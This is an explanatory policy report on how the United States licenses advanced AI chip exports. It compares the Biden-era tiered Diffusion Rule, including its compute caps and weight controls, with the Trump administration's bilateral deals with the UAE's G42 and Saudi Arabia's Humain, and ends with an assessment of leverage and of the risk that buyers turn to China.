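# Should AI chip exports run through bilateral government deals or uniform tiered rules?

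## How AI chip exports are licensed and what the three-tier rule set out

The United States decides which foreign buyers may have the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, which are used to train and run large AI models. It can apply one published set of rules that sorts all countries into tiers, or it can negotiate terms with one government at a time. The Biden administration issued tiered rules in January 2025, but the Trump administration declined to enforce them and made separate arrangements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. People in government and industry still disagree over which approach gives Washington more influence and which does more to keep chips out of China.

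### Export licences and country groups

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department keep a list of controlled items and require a licence before anyone sends them abroad, according to GAO, the audit agency of Congress. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules, decides licence applications and pursues violations. Its authority continues after an item leaves the country. A sale from a dealer in Dubai to a buyer in Kenya (a "reexport") or between two firms in Dubai (an "in-country transfer") can also need American permission.

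Most advanced AI chips never pass through the United States. Nvidia designs its chips in California and has them made in Taiwan. BIS regulates their export through its foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with US technology or software. The version in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archive copy of the January 2025 regulation, covers a foreign-made AI chip if the chip is the direct product of listed US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is the direct product of such technology or software. Chip design software and chipmaking machines depend so heavily on American technology that almost every advanced chip meets one of these conditions.

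An export licence is permission for a particular transaction. BIS announces in advance whether it will review applications under a presumption of approval, meaning it normally grants them, or a presumption of denial, meaning it normally refuses them. A licence exception lets a class of shipments go without an application if the seller and buyer meet its conditions. Because much depends on the destination, BIS sorts countries into lettered groups. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Before 2025, AI chips needed a licence for D:5 and for most countries in two other groups, D:1 and D:4. From November 2023, they also needed one for any destination if the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent company was in D:5 or Macau (Holland & Knight, 2026), so a Chinese company could not avoid the controls by buying through a subsidiary in London.

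### Measuring computing power

BIS adds up chips' total processing performance (TPP) rather than counting chips, because chips differ widely in power and a limit on their number would favor whoever bought the newest ones. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation (the number of binary digits in the values it handles). Nvidia rates its H100 at about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,824 (989 × 16). At 8 bits, the H100 performs about twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so its TPP hardly changes.

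BIS seems to have used the H100 as the unit for the rule's limits, although the regulation does not name it. Every allocation in one of the rule's tables is a multiple of 15,825. The White House fact sheet of January 2025 expressed the limits in "advanced GPUs" (graphics processing units, the type of chip most used for AI). It equated 790 million TPP with 50,000 of them, or 15,800 TPP each, which is the figure used for the H100 conversions below. A chip with twice the H100's TPP would have used up twice as much of an allocation.

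### The three tiers

BIS announced the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", commonly called the Diffusion Rule, on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any destination, then set out who could avoid that requirement and on what terms. The resulting classes of country are commonly called "Tier 1", "Tier 2" and "Tier 3", though the rule itself did not use those names.

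Tier 1 was the United States and 18 close allies: Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand, Canada, the United Kingdom, Norway and ten of the European Union's 27 members (France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Ireland, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden, Denmark and Finland). Poland, Portugal and Austria were among the EU members left out. A licence exception allowed unlimited sales to Tier 1 countries on certain conditions, although the White House described this as "no restrictions". The buyer had to sign a one-time certification promising, among other things, not to pass the chips to companies from outside Tier 1 and not to rent them to such companies for training the most powerful controlled models. The buyer's ultimate parent also had to be from a Tier 1 country, so the German subsidiary of an Indian company did not qualify.

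Tier 3 covered Group D:5 and Macau. Applications for these destinations, or for companies with headquarters there, faced a presumption of denial regardless of quantity. This largely continued existing policy.

Tier 2 was the new part of the rule and covered every other country, from India and Brazil to Switzerland and the Gulf states. A buyer there could receive up to 26.9 million TPP, about 1,700 H100s, in a calendar year from all sellers combined without a licence. The White House called these small purchases "orders", but the regulation applied the limit to a year's purchases and to the ultimate parent company, so a group could not split a large order among its subsidiaries.

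Larger purchases needed a licence and counted towards a national cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The cap covered the total licensed over the three years, and chips exported before 2025 did not count. It did not vary with a country's size, so India and Malta had the same cap. BIS would presume approval until a country reached its cap and deny applications after that.

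BIS could raise a country's cap by up to 100%, to about 100,000 H100s, if its government gave the United States certain assurances. The White House said these would align the country's export controls, clean energy and technology security with American efforts. The list of countries that had given such assurances was empty when the rule was published. Each country would have had to negotiate its place on the list, so even the uniform system had a bilateral component.

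### Trusted data centre operators

None of these allowances was large for companies that build AI data centres. For them, the rule expanded an existing programme of "validated end users", operators that BIS clears in advance to receive chips without a licence for each shipment. The rule created two kinds of validated end user.

Universal validated end users had to come from Tier 1. One approval let them build anywhere outside Tier 3, but they could place no more than 25% of their computing power outside Tier 1 and no more than 7% in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore put up to 250,000 of them in Tier 2 countries, with at most 70,000 in any one. Those 70,000 chips would be more than all the ordinary licence holders in such a country could have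 imported together under the basic cap.

National validated end users could come from any country outside Tier 3 but needed a separate approval for each country where they operated. Each company's ceiling in each country started at 633 million TPP in the first quarter of 2025 (40,000 H100s) and rose in steps to 5.064 billion in 2027 (320,000). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), these ceilings were one generation behind what BIS thought necessary for training the most advanced models. Chips sent to either kind of validated end user did not count toward the national cap, according to BIS's answers for exporters, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

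In return, operators accepted a long list of conditions, set out in a supplement that AGORA reproduces:

- Their data centres had to meet the security standard that the US government applies to cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data, with a yearly check by an accredited outside assessor. Server rooms could have no windows, and a site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.
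- They could have no ties to military or intelligence bodies that US rules restrict, had to remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from their supply chains, and had to report all but very small Chinese shareholdings.
- Anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a Tier 3 country could not have unescorted access to the site.
- Twice a year they had to account to BIS for their chips, facility by facility. National operators also had to list their customers and explain how they would prove that the chips had not left the country. The rule's example was timing signals to nearby secure servers, since a chip that has moved far away takes longer to answer.
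- They could not train the most powerful controlled models outside Tier 1, or for customers from outside it, without permission. Running finished models for customers was allowed, and so was a limited amount of further training.

BIS could revoke the status of an operator that broke the terms.

| Route into a Tier 2 country | Limit | In H100s | Counts towards national cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small purchases | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | about 1,700 | No |
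| Ordinary licences | 790 million TPP per country, 2025–2027 | about 50,000 | Yes |
| Ordinary licences after government assurances | up to 1.58 billion TPP per country | about 100,000 | Yes |
| National validated end user | 633 million TPP per company and country, rising to 5.064 billion | 40,000 to 320,000 | No |
| Universal validated end user | 7% of the company's computing power per country, 25% across all of them | depends on the company | No |

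### Three purchases compared

A company with no Chinese owner and no special status, based in a Tier 2 country, could buy 1,000 H100s, or about 15.8 million TPP, under the exception for small purchases. It would sign a statement for the seller, who would send a copy to BIS within 30 days of shipping. The seller would also give BIS advance notice of any single shipment that reached 3.2 million TPP, roughly 200 chips. The company could buy about 700 more chips that year on the same terms.

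An order for 20,000 chips would come to about 316 million TPP, some 12 times the small-purchase limit. The seller would apply for a licence with a purchase order attached. BIS would presume approval as long as the country had room under its cap, but this order would use 40% of the cap. A third order of the same size would exceed it, however trustworthy the buyer, unless the government had negotiated a higher cap. Buyers could avoid this constraint by obtaining validated status, and a national operator's ceiling was high enough for 20,000 chips from the start.

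An order of 100,000 chips would be twice the basic national cap and would use up all of a doubled one. The realistic route was to become a national validated end user, whose ceiling reached 100,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2025. Approval depended on the buyer's government as well as the buyer's own security. Under one passage of the rule, BIS "may" seek assurances from the host government before approving a national operator, but another passage required an arrangement between the two governments for applicants from Tier 2. If either government later withdrew from the arrangement, BIS could revoke the company's status. The buyer could instead rent computing power from an American or allied operator with universal status, which would keep ownership of the chips.

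### The control on model weights

The Diffusion Rule was also the first to require an export licence for AI model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without paying to train it. According to Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls* (2025), the requirement covered models whose developers had not published the weights, if training had taken more than 10^26 operations on chips subject to US export controls. Companies from Tier 1 could move these weights among Tier 1 countries, and to secure facilities in Tier 2, without a licence. BIS would by default deny licences for recipients from outside Tier 1.

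BIS gives its reasons in the rule's preamble, the opening of which appears in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It cites assessments by US intelligence and homeland security officials that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. Chip limits alone would not have dealt with these risks, because a hostile government that could not buy enough chips to train a frontier model might steal a finished one from a data centre in a third country and run it with far less computing power than training requires. The rule therefore required approved operators to keep controlled weights on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave through any interface, so that nobody could slowly copy a model out.

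In January 2025, Morrison Foerster recorded complaints about the rule as a whole from industry executives, who expected it to hold back development, and from EU officials, who worried about access to chips. The rule's control on model weights exempted published weights and any closed model that needed less training computation than it would take to match the best published one. This made sense because there is little point in guarding a model's weights when anyone can download an equally capable model. But it meant that the control protected only the lead of closed models over open ones, and would cover fewer models as that lead shrank. One counterargument is that new dangerous abilities are likely to appear first in closed models, so even a lead of some months is worth protecting.

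A second weakness is that training computation is a rough measure of what a model can do. The threshold could rise as open models improved, but the rule had no provision for lowering it if better methods produced a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations. Deciding whether a closed model was ahead of the open ones also required comparing scores on "widely used benchmarks", which the rule did not name.

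The control on model weights would have been harder to enforce than the one on chips, because a file can cross a border without passing customs. BIS relied on companies to monitor themselves and one another. It warned cloud providers that helping a customer from outside Tier 1 train a controlled model created a substantial risk of an illegal export, and told them to ask about the customer's plans. The control also covered weights produced abroad on chips subject to US controls, including modified versions of existing models. A Brazilian company that trained a large enough model in Brazil could therefore have needed the US government's permission to send it to its own office in Chile.

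### The Biden administration's case

The administration wanted the rest of the world to use American AI without American companies moving their most important data centres abroad. The White House fact sheet said that the United States should not "offshore this critical technology" and that the world's AI should run "on American rails". In BIS's press release for the rule, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said that the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries while helping American AI to spread. To that end, the rule's percentage limits allowed a universal operator to build more in Tier 2 only if it also built more at home and in allied countries.

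The rule was also meant to curb smuggling. Existing controls barred sellers from shipping chips directly to China, but chips sold freely to a third country could be re-exported to China. A worldwide licence requirement would give BIS a record of large purchases everywhere, and a national cap would limit how many chips could accumulate in a country with weak enforcement. The advantages for trusted operators and cooperative governments gave both a reason to tighten their security.

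Officials also argued that published rules were easier to plan around. BIS said its three-year allocations were meant to give industry predictability while limiting the spread of the largest chip clusters, though it left the numbers after 2027 open because security needs and the industry were changing. The argument is strongest for small buyers and for Tier 1, where the outcome did not depend on anyone's discretion. It is weaker for a large Tier 2 buyer, who could calculate its ceiling years ahead but not know whether its government would reach an arrangement with Washington. Within Tier 2, a country with strict customs controls and one known for smuggling also started with the same cap of 790 million TPP.

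### Non-enforcement and removal

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and until January 2026 to meet the main data centre security standards. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, told enforcement staff not to apply the rule. BIS said it would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with other countries, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). In a statement quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the bureau called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler replacement.

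The rule was complex, as the table above suggests. The other criticisms are harder to judge because exporters never had to comply with it. For the same reason, nobody can show that the caps would have reduced smuggling or kept frontier training in allied countries.

The press release did not repeal the rule, which remained in the regulations for another 18 months. The Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement for companies headquartered in China from one section of the regulations to another, and exporters asked whether that requirement had lapsed when enforcement of the rule ended. BIS answered that it still applied, as Holland & Knight reported in June 2026. Meanwhile, BIS did not issue the simpler replacement. It sent a draft to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws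 AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

BIS formally ended the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in a rule whose main purpose was to add new controls on remote access to chips and on sales to five countries. That rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), rescinded the worldwide licence requirement and the control on model weights, and stated that the Diffusion Rule had never been enforced. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that two parts survived, a licence exception for companies that develop, make or store chips and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Because of that scope, a chip made in Taiwan remains under American jurisdiction wherever it goes, even where its sale no longer needs a licence.

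## How the deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia allocate chips

The Gulf deals grew out of a licence requirement that is older than the Diffusion Rule. In late 2023, BIS extended the chip controls it had imposed on China a year earlier to the UAE, Saudi Arabia and many other countries, so companies in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh needed its permission to import advanced chips. Officials worried that Chinese buyers could obtain leading chips through intermediaries in those countries, according to Fortune's *US Mulls Letting UAE Buy Over a Million Leading Nvidia Chips* (2025). Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) notes that the UAE was then in Group D:4, which holds countries that BIS associates with missile proliferation. Saudi Arabia was in the same group.

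### Microsoft's investment in G42

The requirement was awkward for G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that wanted American chips but used equipment from Huawei, the Chinese technology company under US sanctions. G42 also had ties to the Chinese genetics company BGI and held $100 million of shares in TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the country's president, controlled G42. In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company was winding down its relationships with Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. He said that to go further with American partners, "we simply cannot do much more" with the Chinese ones (Fortune 2023).

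Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and took a seat on its board. By then G42 had removed its Huawei equipment and moved work onto Microsoft's cloud, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Microsoft said a binding agreement with the US and UAE governments backed the investment, and the arrangement gave Microsoft the right to audit how G42 used the technology. G42 gained a partner for new data centres in the Gulf. Some Pentagon officials still doubted that G42 would break with China completely.

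CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* describes the Biden administration's theory that countries taking no side between Washington and Beijing would accept conditions on American chips, because China could not supply an equally good package of chips, models and cloud services. The Trump administration still offered access in return for commitments, but for much larger quantities of chips.

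### The May 2025 framework and the Abu Dhabi campus

On 15 May 2025, two days after BIS announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, unveiled plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The 10-square-mile site would hold data centres with 5 gigawatts (GW) of capacity, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. G42 would build the campus and operate it with American companies.

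The campus was part of a new agreement between the governments, the "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership". Under its main public terms, given in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the computing power is reserved for American "hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies) and other approved cloud providers. The UAE promised to prevent diversion and control access to the technology, and the two governments agreed to strengthen checks on customers. The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

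The governments described the campus by its power supply, and the best-known chip numbers come from the press. Just before the announcement, Fortune reported that US officials were considering sales of more than a million leading Nvidia chips to the UAE. TNW later reported that the partnership's limit was 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year.

The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster costing $30 billion. G42 is building it for OpenAI with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank, according to a company statement carried in AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*. The cluster is named after Stargate, the joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank that builds data centres in the United States. The UAE agreed to invest in those American data centres, so money goes to the United States and chips go to the UAE, with some of the same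 partners involved in both.

### Saudi Arabia and Humain

Saudi Arabia's buyer is Humain, an AI company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Its largest announcements came during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington in November 2025. Elon Musk announced a 500-megawatt (MW) data centre that his company xAI would develop with Humain. On 19 November, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips (Hancock 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*).

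Hours later, the Commerce Department authorised exports to both Humain and G42. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* put the amount at "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)", without specifying whether this was a combined limit. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reported from the department's emailed statement that the limit was 35,000 for each company. Humain therefore had permission for about 6% of the chips it had said that morning it wanted.

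Humain's later plans were also much larger than its authorisation. Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* reported in September 2026 that the company was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors and planned more than 6 GW of capacity in the kingdom. The next month, Humain and Nvidia announced a first step of about 27,000 processors and up to 84 MW, starting in the last quarter of 2026. At that ratio, roughly 3 kW per processor, 35,000 processors would need about 110 MW, and a full 5 GW campus would hold about 1.6 million.

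Both authorisations depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department did not list them, and said that BIS was still discussing them with the companies. One of G42's commitments became public in February 2026, when Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture". This monitoring system would let American officials check that nobody was using G42's UAE clusters in breach of export rules. Less is public about what Saudi Arabia promised. The Commerce statement mentions a US-Saudi AI partnership agreement but gives no Saudi commitments beyond the security and reporting requirements.

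### The authorisations and the old Tier 2 cap

Under the Diffusion Rule, the UAE and Saudi Arabia would both have been in Tier 2, with a cap on ordinary licences of 790 million TPP each for the three years to 2027. Nvidia rates the GB300 at about 15,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 60,000 per chip (15,000 × 4). One company's 35,000 chips therefore come to 2.1 billion TPP:

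35,000 × 60,000 = 2,100,000,000

This is equivalent to 133,000 H100s, or about 2.7 times the national cap. It also exceeds the doubled cap of 1.58 billion TPP that a country could have secured through government assurances. G42 and Humain each received more in one authorisation than all the ordinary licence holders in their country could have received in three years.

The 4-bit figure somewhat overstates the GB300's advantage over the H100, because the H100 has no 4-bit mode and much training uses numbers with more bits. At 8 or 16 bits, the GB300's TPP is about 40,000. That makes the total 1.4 billion, which is 1.8 times the basic cap but within the doubled one. US rules count the highest value, so 2.1 billion is the better figure to compare with the cap.

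The chip's name is another source of uncertainty, because Nvidia also uses "GB300" for a module that contains two of these processors. The totals are based on reading the Commerce Department's word "chips" as single processors. But TNW reports that Xiao expected the first deliveries to bring 200 MW into operation, enough for about 64,000 processors at the ratio in Humain's plan. If the department meant modules, all these totals double.

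This comparison applies only to ordinary licences, because validated end users had separate allocations. If G42 had qualified as a national validated end user, its ceiling in the UAE would have been about 1.58 billion TPP at the end of 2025 and 5.064 billion in 2027. An order of 2.1 billion TPP would have exceeded the ceiling at the time of the authorisation but not in 2027.

### How the Gulf governments present the bargain

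Emirati officials describe the deal as an exchange between partners who invest in each other. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, Al Otaiba (2025) said the November authorisation reflected the two governments' confidence in each other. He listed Emirati investments in American data centres, energy systems, chip factories and critical minerals, and said the two countries were setting a "Gold Standard" for securing chips, models and data. He did not mention China, although the UAE had agreed to cut its AI ties with the country.

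The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* calls the same exchange a "Two-Way Investment Street." The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and its foreign trade minister, Thani Al Zeyoudi, said in July 2026 that the investment was ahead of schedule. The pledge covers far more than AI, so it is hard to tell how much of the money the UAE would have invested without the chips.

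Saudi Arabia presents its data centres mainly as economic policy. Al-Eqtisadiah describes them as central to the plan for growth beyond oil and gas, and reports that both Gulf states promote themselves as reliable suppliers of the land and abundant energy that AI developers need. The Commerce Department justified the authorisations by saying they would promote "continued American AI dominance".

### The UAE rule of July 2026

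The November authorisations gave each company a fixed quantity of chips. On 10 July 2026 BIS replaced that approach for the UAE with a list of approved recipients, set out in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* in the Federal Register. BIS cited the May 2025 agreement, the UAE's export controls and its help during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran.

In the rule, BIS first moved the UAE out of country groups D:3 and D:4, which cover chemical, biological and missile concerns, and into A:5, which includes India, South Korea and many European states. This made more licence exceptions available for goods other than AI chips. For example, a manufacturer could now take a controlled drone to an Emirati trade show for display without a licence.

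Moving the UAE from country group D:4 to A:5 would also have freed AI chips from the licence requirement if BIS had done nothing else. Since May 2025, BIS had enforced the requirement for the most powerful chips mainly by country group, and D:4 was one of the groups covered. BIS therefore announced that it would keep enforcing that requirement for the UAE. For a less powerful class of controlled chips, it named the UAE in the regulation. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* identifies advanced computing as the area where the policy announcement and the legal text differed most. A reader who saw only the move to A:5 could easily and wrongly conclude that anyone in the UAE may now import AI chips freely.

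To qualify, the company that finally receives the chips and all of its end users must be on BIS's list. Some recipients can also use Strategic Trade Authorization, a licence exception that covers military items, satellites and other sensitive goods.

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | Strategic Trade Authorization | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
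| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| Other companies | Only if BIS adds them to the list | Only if BIS adds them to the list | Not specified |

Microsoft's Emirati subsidiary can import chips for a new data centre without a licence and with no end date, and so can the Ministry of Defence. The approval for government agencies does not cover state-owned companies or government contractors, so the national oil company would need a licence or its own place on the list. BIS did not put MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investment company, on the list, but said it intended to look favourably on licence applications involving the company.

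The rule sets no maximum number of chips for anyone on the list. Approved recipients must still comply with separate US restrictions on particular uses and users, including military ones.

A company that wants to join sends BIS a request. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and BIS then has five days to notify the applicant. For Strategic Trade Authorization, BIS says it will assess each applicant's record and ability to comply, as well as American security and foreign policy interests. The rule sets no separate test for companies that want only AI chips.

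G42 and Core42 have the least secure place on the list. BIS expects them to "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. If they do not, they must apply through the same 30-day process to stay on the list. Under a note to the list, their approval expires automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. The rule does not define a U.S. company, so it is unclear whether a new American parent would be enough or Americans would have to own most of the shares.

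The rule applies only to the UAE. Saudi Arabia received neither the change of group nor a similar list, and Humain still needed licences. BIS expected the whole set of changes to save only about 50 licence applications a year, but the rule matters more for the size of the orders that no longer need individual approval.

### G42's ownership and the campus in late 2026

Within days of the rule, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors. According to TNW, Bloomberg reported in early September that executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. G42 had made no final decision and declined to comment on the talks.

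A sale would change G42's formal nationality and give American majority owners control of a company that the UAE regards as its national AI champion. Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake already own shares, alongside the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala, but BIS did not treat their stakes as enough.

Construction is further along than the ownership talks. G42 began building Stargate UAE in 2025 and expected to open the first 200 MW, or 4% of the campus's planned 5 GW, in 2026. On 26 October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still described that capacity as expected.

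The later phases may not be built on a single site. The Straits Times reported that, after Iranian attacks on the Gulf, officials began considering a network of data centres across the UAE, although the first phase was due to continue with added protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned. If most of the later construction starts after April 2027, it will depend on whether G42 still has its approval then.

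### The draft worldwide rule

BIS also considered making similar demands of buyers everywhere. It sent a draft rule to the White House in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. The rule would have tied the conditions for an export to the size of the order, and BIS would have asked for assurances from foreign governments or investment in the United States, both of which the UAE had already offered.

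Like the Diffusion Rule, the draft would have applied worldwide and set stricter requirements for large buyers. But it would also have made investment in the United States a condition of access, which the Diffusion Rule did not. This would have turned a feature of the Gulf deals into a general rule. Much would still have depended on negotiation, because officials would have had to judge whether a government's assurances or investments were sufficient.

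After withdrawing the draft, BIS went back to dealing with countries separately. It eased access for the UAE in July. In November it imposed new licence requirements on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent there would end up elsewhere (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

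## Leverage, equal treatment and public oversight

### Leverage over foreign governments

Supporters of the Gulf deals and of the Diffusion Rule both wanted to use chips as a bargaining tool, but disagreed about where negotiations should start. Under the rule, most countries would have begun with a published cap and negotiated for more. The Trump administration dropped the caps and decided country by country what to ask for.

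A negotiated deal can reflect considerations that a schedule of caps would leave out. In a July 2026 Federal Register notice, BIS justified better treatment for the UAE partly by citing Emirati investment in the United States, which it valued at over $1 trillion, and the country's help against Iran. Neither has much to do with data centre security. BIS also noted that it has an export control officer in the UAE.

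On 8 May 2025, five days before BIS abandoned the rule, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued for keeping its basic structure. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) described the rule as a framework for using chips as leverage, since a government that wanted more than its cap would have to offer something in return. They wanted Washington to make the Gulf states stop investing in China's AI and chip industries, and thought it could press India to lower trade barriers and shift away from Russian oil.

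Their doubts about relying on deals alone were mostly practical. The Biden administration had taken months to help broker the agreement between Microsoft and G42, and it never reached a broader one with the UAE government. Four departments (Commerce, Defense, Energy and State) can vote to deny a licence application or add conditions to it, so thousands of applications could stall without a general policy. Officials might also accept too little in return for advanced chips, such as larger purchases of American soybeans, or ask for so much that buyers might go to China.

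The UAE's concessions came at different times, under different American policies:

| Date | What the UAE or G42 did | American policy at the time |
|---|---|---|
| By April 2024 | G42 removed its Huawei equipment | Licence requirement of 2023, with no caps |
| May 2025 | The UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China, check customers more strictly and invest in American data centres | Licence requirement of 2023; BIS had just dropped the Diffusion Rule |
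| By February 2026 | G42 agreed to build a monitoring system for American officials | Licence requirement of 2023, with up to 35,000 chips authorised for G42 |
| From February 2026 | The UAE helped the American campaign against Iran | Licence requirement of 2023, until BIS created the list of approved recipients in July |

In every row, Emirati companies needed American permission to import advanced chips under a general rule that predates both policies. G42 broke with Huawei too early for either the caps or President Trump's deal to explain it. The May 2025 commitments are better evidence for the administration, which obtained the government-to-government agreement its predecessor had failed to get, but it also offered far more chips. Nobody can know what the UAE would have conceded in exchange for a doubled cap and validated status for G42.

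The investment figure does not settle the question either, because BIS did not say how much of the $1 trillion arrived after the May 2025 agreement or depended on it. Saudi Arabia is even harder to assess because few of its commitments are public. Either it gave less than the UAE for an equally large authorisation, or the US and Saudi governments have not disclosed what it gave.

The logjam that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy feared did not occur, because the administration never used a worldwide licence requirement as its opening position. After May 2025, most buyers in India and Switzerland could import chips freely, so their governments had no reason to offer anything in return. Washington gave up leverage over most of the old Tier 2 when it dropped the caps, but kept it over the countries that the 2023 rule already restricted.

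The United States has since given up some of its leverage over the UAE as well. When Emirati buyers needed a licence for each purchase, American officials could refuse the next one. Government agencies and eight American companies now have approval with no end date, so BIS would have to revoke it to cut off their access. Licences for G42 had been contentious, partly because the company might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce Department official quoted in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) said the new arrangement would end the debate within the administration. BIS has kept the most leverage over G42 itself, whose approval is due to expire in April 2027.

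### Whether buyers would turn to China

American chip and cloud companies mostly opposed the Diffusion Rule, though for different reasons. Nvidia called it "misguided". Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs, wrote that the rule would do nothing for American security and would weaken the country's competitiveness, but he did not say in that statement who would replace American suppliers. According to Virtualization Review (2025), the trade associations for chip companies (the Semiconductor Industry Association) and makers of chipmaking tools (SEMI) complained in a letter to President Biden. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that the rule risked "ceding strategic markets to our competitors", in a statement quoted by TecEx.

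Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, which may change the company's approach to Washington. Reuters' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026) noted that his departure could affect American policy on chip exports.

Oracle made the most explicit prediction about China, in two posts by Ken Glueck, an executive vice president, about drafts of the rule. Glueck (2024) said in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* that the rule guaranteed the United States would cede most of the world's advanced AI installations to China. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, Glueck (2025) claimed that it would shrink the global chip market for American companies by 80% and hand it to Chinese ones. He gave no calculation for that number, and the published rule left Tier 2 buyers several ways to keep importing American chips.

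Glueck's argument about costs was stronger. He pointed out that thousands of existing commercial data centres did not meet the security standard for validated operators and had no other reason to meet it. He accepted that the US government should control the use of AI for weapons of mass destruction and the development of the most advanced models. But he thought it could do so by monitoring the few sites large enough for such work, which use too much electricity to hide.

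In February 2025, Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* made a narrower complaint, objecting to the caps and to putting countries such as Poland, India and Israel in the second tier. The company's president, Brad Smith, wanted to keep the security standards and the limits on how customers could use AI, according to Globes' *Microsoft* (2025). He also asked for more resources for the Commerce Department to speed up approvals and strengthen enforcement. Without changes, he wrote, the rule would become "a gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector".

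These predictions assume that the caps would have left many buyers short of chips and that Chinese manufacturers had enough good chips to fill the gap. The first assumption seems doubtful for most countries, at least initially. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy noted that most data centres contain far fewer than 50,000 H100s, though they expected India to reach its cap quickly.

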